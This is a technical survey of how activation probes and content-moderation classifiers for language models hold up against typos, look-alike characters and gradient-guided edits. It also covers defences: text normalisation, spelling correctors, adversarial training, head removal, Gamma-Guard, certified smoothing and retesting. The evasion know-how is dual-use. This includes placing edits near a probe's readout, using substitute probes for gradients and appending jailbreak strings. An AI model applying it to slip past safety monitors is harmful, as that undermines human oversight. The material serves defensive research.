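There are two opposite expectations about how well a probe should withstand guided edits. One is that sharing a network with a public model makes the probe vulnerable. A tester who has the language model can compute how the activations respond to a change in any input embedding. By the chain rule, multiplying that response by $w$ gives the gradient of the probe's score. The tester lacks only $w$ and $b$, which total 4,097 numbers for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The tester could train a substitute probe on public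 data, and the substitute's guidance would carry over to the real probe in proportion to the cosine between their vectors.

The other expectation is that a probe is harder to evade because it uses the chat model's own activations. A misspelling can confuse a separate classifier while the chat model still interprets the request correctly. An edit that evades a probe has to change activations that the chat model itself uses, and too large a change might make the model misinterpret the request. This protection would apply only when a language model has to act on the text. If a website uses a language model and a probe only to moderate comments, an insult still works when the model misinterprets it, because only people need to understand it.

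The protection also depends on the probe reading something that the model needs in order to understand the request. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, give reasons to doubt that probes do this. They trained probes on the final layer of seven language models. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on texts from the same datasets as their training data, but caught only 0 to 30.5% of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. On the original datasets, simple classifiers that count words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

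Wang's group then kept the phrasing of harmful requests but made their content innocent, as in "How to make a bread". The probes correctly accepted only 8 to 37% of these. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes accepted 83 to 100%. In a separate test, probes flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained threatening words, such as how to kill a Python process. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points to a likely reason: harmful and harmless requests in most datasets use visibly different vocabularies. Editing a word that the probe relies on could therefore fool it without preventing the model from understanding the request.

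Sparse autoencoders, networks that convert activations into a list of features that people can label, behave similarly. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the features before and after the edit by about 30%. Tokens chosen to disturb the features more strongly rarely appeared in the language model's summaries of the text, which suggests that the edits changed the features much more than the model's understanding.

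Reading the chat model's activations may still help if the alternative is another separate classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, scores on adversarial conversations were less correlated between a probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. Edits chosen using a separate classifier might therefore transfer less well to a probe, although the researchers did not test this with small edits.

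### How far a typo moves the activations

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) is the most direct study of how typos affect probes. The researchers first measured how typos change the activations of three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words, put a neighbouring-key typo at various places, and compared the activations with those for the clean text at four layers of each model.

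At the edited token, the activation vector rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length hardly changed. There was no consistent trend from early to late layers. The researchers used only typos that left the number of tokens in the word unchanged, so each measurement compares the activations of two different tokens at the same position. Some rotation is therefore expected, and a large rotation does not prove that the model has lost the word's meaning.

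The rotation limits how much a linear probe's score can change. If the vector keeps its length $R$ and turns through an angle $\theta$, its old and new positions form a triangle with two sides of length $R$. The third side is the distance between them:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert = 2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

At 43 degrees this distance is $2R \times 0.366$, or $0.73R$, and at 56 degrees it is $0.94R$. The score changes by $w \cdot (x' - x)$, which is at most the length of $w$ times the distance. It reaches that limit only if the activations move exactly along $w$.

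Suppose $R$ is 10 and $w$ has length 0.5. A rotation of 43 degrees could then change the score by at most $0.73 \times 10 \times 0.5$, or about 3.7. With 4,096 activations, a movement of the same size in a random direction would typically change the score by about one sixty-fourth of that, or 0.06. Guidance could therefore in principle help a lot by finding edits that move the activations in a harmful direction. But edits to real text can move the activations only in certain ways, and the bound does not show whether any typo comes close to the worst possible movement.

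About ten tokens after the typo, the rotation had fallen to less than 15% of its size at the edited token. This held at all four layers measured in Llama and at the deepest layer measured in the other two models. Later tokens are the same in both versions of the text, so the typo can affect them only through attention, which mixes its effect with information from other tokens.

A probe at the end of the message therefore usually reads activations that have rotated by much less than 43 degrees. The table gives the average rotation at that position in Llama's final layer and the largest change in the invented probe's score that rotation could cause.

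| Edit | Tokens before the readout | Rotation | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 0.30 |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 | 4.7° | 0.41 |
| Question mark to full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 0.69 |
| Question mark to slash | 1 | 26.4° | 2.28 |

For comparison, two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6 degrees at the same position. If the invented probe gave a text a score of 2.1 and had a threshold of 0, only the slash could change its classification. These are averages, and short messages can be much more vulnerable to edits because every word is close to the end. In one example, the edits to a six-word question about the capital of France rotated the readout by 44.2 degrees.

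Two typos had roughly additive effects. When they were far apart, their combined shift was 1.8 to 2 times the shift from a single typo.

### Detection after about three typos

David, Fomin and LeVi then trained probes to separate malicious messages from harmless ones, using 168,440 texts from 29 public datasets. About a third of the texts were malicious, including harmful requests, scams and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text to make a model disobey its user or operator. All the probes read the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

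The test applied up to five edits to each message, including a typo in the last word, another typo at least three words earlier, a misplaced capital and changes to the final punctuation. Some edits did not apply to every message, so each message received about three on average. At a 1% false-positive rate, the single-position probe detected 97.4% of malicious messages before the edits and 85.4% after them, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

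The edits barely changed the probability for the median malicious message, but they lowered it by at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 5% of malicious messages.

The researchers put most of the edits near the readout because the earlier measurements had shown that edits there have the largest effect. The placement was therefore not random, even though they did not use the probe's scores or gradients to choose edits. Three typos scattered through a long message would probably do less damage than these. In a second test, they put typos in every second word, and detection fell by only 6.9 percentage points, even though this changed many more characters.

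The 12-point loss is also not an attack success rate, because the researchers reset the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of edited harmless messages, whereas a service would keep its original threshold. The edits raised the scores of some harmless messages, so the reset threshold was probably higher. With the original threshold, the probe might have caught more of the edited malicious messages.

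To check whether the language models still understood the edited text, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare their answers to clean and edited versions of 100 prompts. Claude judged that the model had interpreted the request the same way in 94.6% of 594 pairs, across both kinds of edit and all three models. It rated the answers equivalent in 82 to 96% of pairs after the roughly three clustered edits, depending on the model and the type of prompt, but in only 50 to 76% when every second word had a typo. Of the 294 pairs with malicious prompts, 12 switched from an answer to a refusal and 15 from a refusal to an answer.

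These results suggest that a probe can fail on text that the model still understands. They would be more convincing if the judge had examined the messages that the probe missed, because a probe that fails on 12% of messages and a model that misreads a few per cent could be failing on some of the same ones.

### Reading one token or many

The researchers tested five readouts with the clustered edits and with typos in every second word. The two middle columns give the change in detection rate, in percentage points, at a 1% false-positive rate. The last column gives the detection rate for unedited malicious messages from datasets left out of training.

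| Readout | Clustered edits | Every second word | Clean text, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single position | -12.0 | -6.9 | 38.9% |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | -0.9 | -4.5 | 44.3% |
| Mean of all tokens, small neural network | -0.3 | -16.8 | 40.6% |
| Attention over all tokens | -0.5 | -3.8 | 46.3% |
| Maximum over all tokens | -0.5 | -3.9 | 44.3% |

A few edits near the end did little harm to any readout that used more than one token. Replacing the single-position linear probe with a small neural network at the same position did not help. The network lost 12.5 points, so the problem was the readout's position rather than the classifier's simplicity.

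When edits were spread throughout the text, the plain average over all tokens did worst, because about half of the words it averaged contained typos. Attention and maximum readouts can still rely on tokens that the typos left intact, as in the ten-token example. The difference between the attention and maximum readouts is well within the variation across repeated runs.

### Two remedies that keep a single readout

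The first remedy is to train the probe on edited text. The researchers applied a random mixture of one to four kinds of edit near the end of each training message, then tested the probe on the original set of clustered edits. Detection on edited text rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the loss, and detection on clean text stayed at about 97.5%. The training edits closely resembled the test edits, so other edits might do more damage.

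The second remedy is to have the probe read activations farther from the edits. The service adds a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and the probe reads the activations at the end of that passage. The language model then discards the extra tokens and answers from the original text. It does not have to process the message twice, because it stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache.

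With a probe retrained at the new position, detection was 99.3% on clean text and 98.7% on edited text, so the loss from editing fell from 12 points to 0.6. The extra tokens added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds to a batch of 32. Placing the passage in a separate system message rather than in the user's message roughly halved the remaining rotation.

The wording of the passage can also improve detection on clean text. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested eight conditions, including no added passage, on three models, using datasets left out of training. An instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma, but only 0.6 on Qwen, which was already near the maximum. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well. An unrelated fact about the ocean had no effect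 on Llama. They did not repeat the typo tests, so it is unclear whether the wording affects robustness to edits.

### Results on unseen datasets

A probe that already misses most malicious messages can look robust because edits have few detections left to remove. To test the probes on unfamiliar data, David, Fomin and LeVi trained them on 28 of the 29 datasets at a time and tested them on the one left out. Only seven datasets contained both malicious and harmless texts, which are needed to test detection at a fixed false-positive rate. On these seven, the single-position probe detected an average of 38.9% of unedited malicious messages, compared with 97.4% when training and test messages came from the same datasets.

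The clustered edits lowered the average detection rate of 38.9% by only 3.5 points, but the effect varied widely between datasets. On the two where the probe still worked well, detection fell from 93.5% to 85.4% and from 82.4% to 71.2%. On another dataset, detection was 0.5% before any edit, so typos could hardly lower it.

The fixed passage raised detection of clean messages from unseen datasets to 47.2%, but the edits then lowered detection by 4.5 points instead of 3.5. A one-point difference means little across seven very different datasets, but there is no sign of the near-complete recovery seen in the main experiment. *Latent Undertow* also tested probes on only one layer of one language model, and only against edits chosen without the probe's scores. The rotation measurements on the other two models do not show how much detection their probes would lose.

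### Lessons from probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of unfamiliar input in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the training texts were short, but some test prompts contained hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code.

| Readout | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
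|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens limits the effect of one damaged token, but it can also hide a short harmful request inside a long harmless text. Taking the highest token score keeps the request visible, but among 900,000 harmless tokens, one is likely to score high by accident. The researchers selected a probe that computes an attention-weighted average of the scores within each ten-token window and takes the highest average. This should also reduce the effect of a single typo, although they did not test it on typos.

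Their thresholds were chosen by weighting a percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a percentage point of missed attacks. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6% on the test data, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompts, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Passing the 8% of prompts with intermediate scores to Gemini reduced the error further, though with wide uncertainty. In such a system, an edit that only lowers the probe's score into the intermediate range has not succeeded, because Gemini then classifies the prompt as well, so a tester has to record the whole system's final verdict.

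The work informed Google's use of probes in public versions of Gemini, but Kramár's team acknowledges that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Guided edits of limited size

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) report in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that optimisation with full access has defeated activation probes, although some designs resisted better and evasion made the model worse at a complex task. That loss of performance gives some support to the idea that sharing the model's activations protects a probe, but the protection was far from complete. The result is also weak evidence about the effect of three typos in a request, because the number and kind of changes allowed limit what an attacker can do.

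*Latent Undertow* cites an earlier study in which character edits aimed at harmful keywords lowered probe accuracy from about 95% to about 80% on four language models. That drop is not directly comparable to the 12-point drop from clustered typos, which was measured in detection at a 1% false-positive rate. In the GPT-2 experiment by Chan and colleagues, gradient-guided replacements changed the internal activations more than random replacements at the same positions. However, the replacements did not have to preserve the meaning, and the experiment did not use a probe to read the activations.

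*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) tests a probe that detects AI agents exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. Replacing one token in a sequence that the probe rated almost certainly innocent raised the score from 0.003 to 0.877. A single token can therefore change a probe's score abruptly, but the sequence was artificial rather than a real message, and the edit made it look more suspicious, not less.

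The good results for attention and maximum readouts may not hold against guided edits. Suppose only two of ten tokens in a message score above the threshold. A random pair of typos hits both on average once in 45 tries, while someone who can compute the token scores can choose to edit those two. The fixed passage after the message protects the probe from typos that happen to fall near the end of the message, but a tester who knows the passage can include it when computing gradients and could search for words that still affect the activations 30 tokens later.

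It is still unknown how much damage a guided search could do with three typos that leave a request readable. A direct test would compare three ways of choosing three typos for the same requests: at random, with gradients from a substitute probe trained on public data, and with gradients from the real probe. For every request that got past the probe, researchers would also have to check whether the language model still interpreted it correctly. If the substitute probe's edits did nearly as much damage as the real one's, keeping $w$ secret would offer little protection. If most of the successful edits also made the model misinterpret the request, sharing the model's activations would have protected the probe.

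## Strengthening a classifier and testing it again

The fixed passage and the other remedies for activation probes help only a service that reads a language model's activations. A team with any content classifier can clean the text before classification, add edited texts to the training data or change the network. These changes can make the classifier worse on unedited text, and each leaves some kinds of edit as effective as before.

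### Normalising characters

The easiest repair replaces unusual characters with ordinary ones before the tokenizer splits the text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-written text, describes three steps: deleting invisible zero-width characters, using a table of 47 pairs to replace look-alikes with the letters they resemble (a Cyrillic "а" becomes a Latin "a"), and applying NFKC, a Unicode standard form that turns decorative letters into plain ones. The table is needed because NFKC doesn't convert look-alikes from different alphabets, which Unicode counts as different characters. Unicode lists these look-alikes separately from NFKC, as *Stringalign* (2026) explains.

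Cleaning can undo such edits almost completely. It exactly restored 97% of documents in which zero-width characters had broken up every word. One detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written texts containing these characters, but only 1.0% after cleaning.

A longer table of look-alikes is not always better. Unicode's full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the 47-pair table, but detection didn't recover, and four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more clean human text. The shorter table didn't increase these false positives, presumably because it leaves ordinary characters alone. An empty table can also hurt detection. In *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025), a study of fraudulent business emails, one detector caught 93.1% of edited emails with a full table and 50.7% with an empty one. A detector based on word counts caught over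 98% with either table.

For their Polish classifier, Górski and colleagues wrote a program that also rejoins letters separated by spaces, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits back into letters, but leaves numbers and web addresses alone. Average macro F1 on edited prompts rose from 0.405 to 0.473, compared with 0.496 on clean prompts, and the share of changed label decisions fell from 8.7% to 3.0%. The score rose from 0.296 to 0.476 on prompts with repeated letters, the edit that had done the most damage, but only from 0.343 to 0.426 on prompts with the heavy combination of edits. The researchers call this test a "partly closed loop" because they wrote both the edits and the rules that reverse them. Nearly all the prompts are harmful, so the test also can't show whether the rules cause false alarms.

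Text should be normalised when a classifier is in use, not during training. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of machine-written text, originally normalised its training texts as well. This removed the odd characters that could have helped the model learn to resist such edits, so the final version trains on raw text.

None of this helps against "idoit", which contains only ordinary letters.

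### Correcting the spelling

A spelling corrector can turn "idoit" back into "idiot" before the classifier reads it. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) built such a corrector in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. For each word, the corrector takes the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, then uses the surrounding words to predict the correct word. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change this input.

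The corrector has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It can leave any other word unchanged, pass it to a second model with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a".

The researchers tested these options on film reviews. They allowed a swap, deletion, insertion or neighbouring-key typo inside any word of four or more letters, except very common words. To find a single edit, they tried every possibility until the verdict changed. To find a pair, they kept the edit that lowered the classifier's confidence most, then tried every second edit. They ran this search on the corrector and classifier together. The table gives BERT's accuracy, including for two versions retrained on edited reviews instead of being given a corrector.

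| Repair | Clean text | One guided edit | Two guided edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Training on guided typos | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Existing spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| New corrector, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| New corrector, larger second model | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
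| New corrector, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

With the neutral word, the attack success rate for one edit fell from about 49% to 15%, and accuracy on clean text fell by 2 points. Swaps no longer had any effect, but inserted letters still lowered accuracy to 78.0%. Human readers found that 48 of 50 successful edits preserved the sentiment.

The most accurate corrector did not give the most protection. The version with a second model got 6.9% of words wrong in heavily misspelt text, while the neutral-word version got 10.6% wrong. Pruthi and colleagues explain the difference through what they call sensitivity, the number of different inputs that a set of typos can produce for the classifier:

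$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{average of } \frac{\text{distinct corrected texts}}{\text{misspelt versions tried}}$$

For a classifier like BERT, 100 typos produced about 30 different inputs when the corrector left unknown words unchanged, 15 when it used the second model for them, and 11 when it replaced them with the neutral word. An attacker has fewer outcomes to choose from when many typos lead to the same corrected text.

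Replacing unknown words with a neutral word is risky for a content classifier. If "idiot" were missing from the corrector's vocabulary, "You are a complete idiot" would become "You are a complete a", and the toy classifier would allow the insult although nobody had edited it. A milder form of this problem appeared in the researchers' test of whether BERT could recognise paraphrases. The corrector replaced correctly spelt names, and accuracy on 200 unedited sentence pairs fell from 89% to 84%. A team should therefore add the words its rule depends on, including current slang, to the corrector's vocabulary.

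*NeuSpell* (2020) reports that its corrector did better than the 2019 one in most of the same tests. But a corrector is likely to miss "weak" written in place of "week", because both are real words, and it does not undo synonym swaps. The 2019 test also left out edits to the first or last letter of a word, which its corrector relies on more than the letters between them.

### Training on edited text

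A team can instead leave the text alone and train the classifier on edited examples. On film reviews, this helped little or reduced accuracy. After training on random typos, BERT's accuracy against guided typos fell from 45.8% to 41.0%. The researchers also tried guided training, in which they repeatedly searched for typos that fooled the current model and added some of them to its training data. Accuracy rose by only 1.2 points for one edit and fell by 4.4 points for two. They found that the retrained models fitted the training examples well but failed when the typos hit words that had not been misspelt in training.

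A later experiment with a different kind of noise gave much better results. Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024), in *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, trained a DistilBERT classifier called Adversarial Prompt Shield to flag harmful messages followed by a string of meaningless text. In one version, the added strings were random. In another, the strings added to one set of harmful requests came from a single round of a gradient search on a chat model, which approximated a full attack with less computation. A comparison model was trained on strings produced by the full search.

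On ordinary test texts, the model trained without noise had an average F1 of 73.9, compared with 73.5 for the one trained with random strings and 73.4 for the one trained with the imitation. When the researchers added random strings to the test texts, the F1 of the model trained without noise fell to 60.4, while the other two stayed at 73.4 and 73.2.

They then used strings from the full search, aimed at three chat models. Without a classifier, between 25.0% and 44.9% of the harmful requests got a harmful answer. With a classifier trained on random strings, the rate was 1.3 to 1.9%, and with one trained on the imitation or the real attack strings, it was zero. Random strings thus gave nearly the whole benefit, though each took less than a tenth of a second to produce, compared with about 2 seconds for the imitation and 61 to 102 seconds for the full search.

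The test was easy because the attack strings were chosen to affect the chat models, not the classifier. Kim and colleagues also didn't compare the classifier with a version trained on the same requests without noise, so it is unclear how much the noise contributed. Every training text with an imitation string was harmful, so the classifier may have learned to flag the strings themselves. A test with only harmful requests can't show whether this happened.

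The same mistake is easy to make with typos. If a team misspells only violating texts, the classifier can learn that misspellings indicate a violation, and will then flag harmless texts that contain typos. The training data needs misspelled harmless texts too.

These two experiments differ in what the classifier has to learn. A meaningless string leaves the request intact, so the classifier only has to ignore the addition, which it can learn from training on random strings. A typo damages the word that carries the violation, so the classifier has to recover that word from the misspelling. Training on "beuatiful" may not help it much to recognise "idoit". The film-review experiment is therefore the better guide for typos, and there a corrector worked better than training on either kind of noise.

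### Switching off attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried to find the parts of their toxicity classifiers that the edits exploit. BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 attention heads, twelve per layer, and each head mixes information between tokens in its own way. They set each head's output to zero, one head at a time, and measured the classifier's loss on texts whose edits had fooled it. The head whose removal lowered the loss most was the first candidate for permanent removal.

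Removing a single attention head from RoBERTa trained on the Jigsaw dataset of Wikipedia comments raised its accuracy on the edited texts by 70.4 points, from nearly zero. For BERT, the gain was 50.5 points. On ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minorities, removing one head raised accuracy by only about 24 points for either model.

The next table compares removing two heads with two kinds of retraining. One kind shifts the embeddings in the most damaging direction during training. The other, data augmentation, adds one edited text to the training data for every three clean texts. Each cell gives accuracy on clean text, then on edited text.

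| Classifier | No repair | Two heads removed | Shifted embeddings | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% / 0.0% | 94.7% / 66.0% | 95.0% / 42.7% | 88.7% / 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% / 0.0% | 93.9% / 73.1% | 94.9% / 69.0% | 83.6% / 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% / 0.2% | 81.4% / 29.1% | 83.2% / 35.0% | 82.9% / 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% / 0.0% | 85.5% / 29.8% | 86.9% / 38.7% | 86.5% / 58.9% |

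Data augmentation did best on ToxiGen, without lowering accuracy on clean text. On Jigsaw, it lowered clean-text accuracy by 6 to 11 points, leaving both classifiers less accurate than one that never flags anything, which would be right about 92% of the time. The figures for shifted embeddings come from the best of ten training rounds, so they overstate how well the method works. For example, RoBERTa's 69.0% on Jigsaw fell to 12.4% after one more round.

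Removing attention heads appears to be the best repair on Jigsaw, but almost all of the gain is on harmless comments rather than the toxic ones the classifier is meant to catch. The researchers varied the share of toxic comments in the test set. On clean text, removing two heads from RoBERTa lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when 10% of the comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90% were. These figures imply that the removal reduced detection of toxic comments by about 41 points and false alarms by about 3 points. On edited text, it raised accuracy by 87.1 points with 10% toxic comments and by 9.9 points with 90%, which implies a gain of about 97 points on harmless comments and almost none on toxic ones.

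The removed heads mainly signal toxicity, as Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude. Without them, RoBERTa stops flagging the harmless comments that the edits had made it flag, but it still misses the edited toxic comments and now misses many unedited ones too. This makes the repair a poor choice for stopping edited insults with this classifier.

The ToxiGen result is less impressive but more useful. By the same calculation, RoBERTa gains about 40 points on edited toxic texts, while false alarms on clean text rise by about 3 points.

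Removing one of Llama Guard 2's 1,024 attention heads raised its accuracy on edited ToxiGen texts from 3.3% to 40.6%. The paper's abstract reports this gain alongside a loss of at most 0.6 points on unedited texts, but according to the limitations section, the researchers did not measure that loss for Llama Guard 2.

### Gamma-Guard

Another way to change the network is to add small trainable parts and leave the original weights alone. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, put an adapter directly after the embedding layer of two guard models, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3. It adds a correction to each embedding $x$:

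$$\tilde{x} = x + \gamma\,\Delta(x)$$

$\Delta$ is a small network that compresses 4,096 numbers into 512 and expands them again. The factor $\gamma$ starts at or very near zero, so the guard model initially behaves as before, and training increases the correction as needed. Other small components adjust the attention in every fifth layer, and a filter smooths the activations in the first few layers. Together, these additions increase the number of parameters by less than 0.1% and the running time by about 2%.

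The researchers trained the additions on 300 original and 300 edited texts. They then tested twelve attack methods, including word replacement, added strings and the rewriting of whole sentences. These are some of the results for Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers for testing guard models:

| Test | Original guard model | With Gamma-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 100% | 92% |
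| TextFooler | 0% | 96% |
| PWWS | 0% | 96% |
| GeneticAttack | 0% | 90% |

Accuracy under TextFooler was 66% with only the adapter after the embeddings, so the changes to attention contributed much of the gain. The weakest result was on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, where one sentence-rewriting method still reduced accuracy to 66%.

Each figure comes from 100 texts, so the 96% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 90 to 98%, and the 92% on clean text with about 85 to 96%. The improvement over 0% is far too large to be due to chance, but the loss of accuracy on clean text could be anywhere from 4 to 15 points.

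The starting score on clean text was 100% because Lv and colleagues accepted a label only when Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human check agreed. Llama Guard 3 was therefore right on every clean text in the test, and changing it could not improve the score. A test that included the original model's mistakes might show a different change in the score.

The edited training texts came from the same three datasets as the test texts and covered the same broad families of attack: added strings, replaced words and rewritten sentences. High accuracy on all twelve methods therefore doesn't show that Gamma-Guard would be accurate on an unfamiliar kind of edit. The researchers could have tested this, for instance, by training it without any replaced words and then running TextFooler, which replaces words. Testing it on ordinary typos would also be informative.

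Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed harmful requests from harmless ones wrongly flagged. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a guard model that labeled everything "unsafe" would score 100% on it. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers ran the twelve attacks again on the repaired guard models or reused texts that the original models had misclassified.

### Certified verdicts

The repairs so far have been tested only against particular edits. A certified method guarantees that no edit within a stated limit changes the verdict, however the edit was found. *CluCERT* (2025) defines a text's certified radius as a number $d$ such that changing any $d$ or fewer words does not change the verdict.

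The most common approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many randomly damaged copies of a text and takes a vote. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a version that deletes tokens at random, and *CERT-ED* (2024) applied it to text with more than two labels. Suppose the program deletes each token with probability $q$, and someone has replaced $r$ tokens. In a share $q^r$ of the copies, all the replaced tokens disappear, and what remains is identical to a copy of the original text. If the classifier flags a share $p$ of the original's copies, the share $p'$ for the edited text must therefore satisfy

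$$p' \ge p - (1 - q^r)$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.95$, the bound is 0.54 for five replaced tokens and 0.48 for six, so a majority vote still flags the text after any five replacements. Because the program estimates $p$ from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

The drawback is that the classifier must recognise a violation with nine tenths of the tokens missing. In "You are a complete idiot", the insult remains in only one copy in ten, so the toy classifier would allow the sentence even without an edit. *RS-Del* lets developers flag a text on less than half the votes, which protects better against edits to violating texts but causes more false alarms.

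A certified radius covers edits that change a text's meaning as well as those that preserve it, so a short insult can't have a useful certificate. Replacing one word turns "You are a complete idiot" into "You are a complete genius", which a good classifier should allow. Certification suits long texts with many signs of a violation. The radius is also measured in tokens, so a single typo that breaks one token into three counts as three edits.

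Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the deletion rate depend on the text's length, since longer texts remain recognisable after more deletions. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean text. Even an increase of 30 orders of magnitude may amount to only about five extra edits, because in a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, each further replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

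Narrower guarantees reduce accuracy less. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies LLaVA-Guard, a guard model for images and text. Random replacements throughout the prompt damaged its meaning and lowered accuracy, so the paper certifies the text only against additions to the end of the prompt. This approach leaves the original request intact but gives no protection against typos inside it.

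*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) instead uses mathematical proof to look for failures. It defines harmful regions in a model's activation space and checks whether the classifier flags every point inside them. Every classifier it tested, built on BERT, GPT-2 or Llama-3.1-8B, missed some points. The missed points may not correspond to any text a person could write, just as a changed embedding may not match any real token.

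### Why old edits overstate the gain

Without a certificate, the only evidence that a repair worked is another test, and the quickest test reuses the earlier edited texts. These texts are a biased sample because the search selected them for fooling the old classifier. If a test keeps only successful edits, the old classifier's accuracy on them is zero by construction, so almost any change to the classifier will raise it.

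Suppose a team teaches the toy classifier to recognise words with two neighbouring letters swapped. If all the old edits were swaps, such as "idoit", their success rate drops from 100% to 0%. A new search finds "idipt", which replaces a letter instead, and succeeds every time. Random typos, drawn equally from the six operations, had a 20% chance of getting "You are a complete idiot" past the classifier before the change and have about a 17% chance after it.

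Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested their repairs on saved edits chosen on the unrepaired classifier. They chose the heads on one half of the edited texts and confirmed the gain on the other half, where results differed by at most 1 point. Because both halves came from the same saved edits, this shows only that the gain extends to more edits of the same origin. Pruthi and colleagues searched for new edits after each repair, and guided training then brought almost no gain. The attacks and tasks differ too much to attribute the whole contrast to the new search, but reusing edits would produce a difference in this direction.

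A new search has to test edits against normalisation, spelling correction and the classifier together. If the tester chooses edits using the classifier alone, the corrector may undo them, even though other typos would have got past both. Gradients also can't pass through a corrector that outputs whole words, so the tester should also search using the full system's scores.

The repair may also shift all the scores, so the tester sets a new threshold at the same false-positive rate before choosing any edits. The edit budget, query budget and validity rules stay the same. If the repaired version catches fewer unedited texts, its attack success rate is calculated over fewer texts, so the tester should also report the number of texts caught after editing.

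As a further control, the team retrains the original classifier on the same data from a different random start, without any repair, and tests it on the old edits. This measures how much of the gain on those edits is spurious.

### A worked retest

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has 1,000 violating texts and sets each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts. Guided and random edits both change three words per text. The old guided edits come from a search on the original classifier, and the fresh ones come from a new search on the classifier named at the top of the column. Each cell gives the number of texts caught, with the attack success rate in brackets. For simplicity, no edit makes a classifier catch a text it missed before.

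| Test | Original | Retrained, no repair | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 900 | 900 | 880 |
| Random edits | 810 (10%) | 810 (10%) | 836 (5%) |
| Old guided edits | 270 (70%) | 540 (40%) | 792 (10%) |
| Fresh guided edits | 270 (70%) | 270 (70%) | 484 (45%) |

On the old edits, the repair lowers the attack success rate by 60 points. Retraining without any repair lowers it by 30 points on the same edits, even though the retrained classifier is exactly as weak as the original against fresh edits. The repair lowers the success rate of fresh edits by 25 points.

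The difference affects whether the repair is worthwhile. Per 1,000 violating texts, the repaired classifier catches 20 fewer than the original when the texts are unedited and 214 more when they have fresh guided edits. The repair therefore catches more violations overall once about 8.5% of violating texts have fresh guided edits, assuming the rest are unedited. With the old edits, where the repair caught 522 more per 1,000, that threshold would have been 3.7%.
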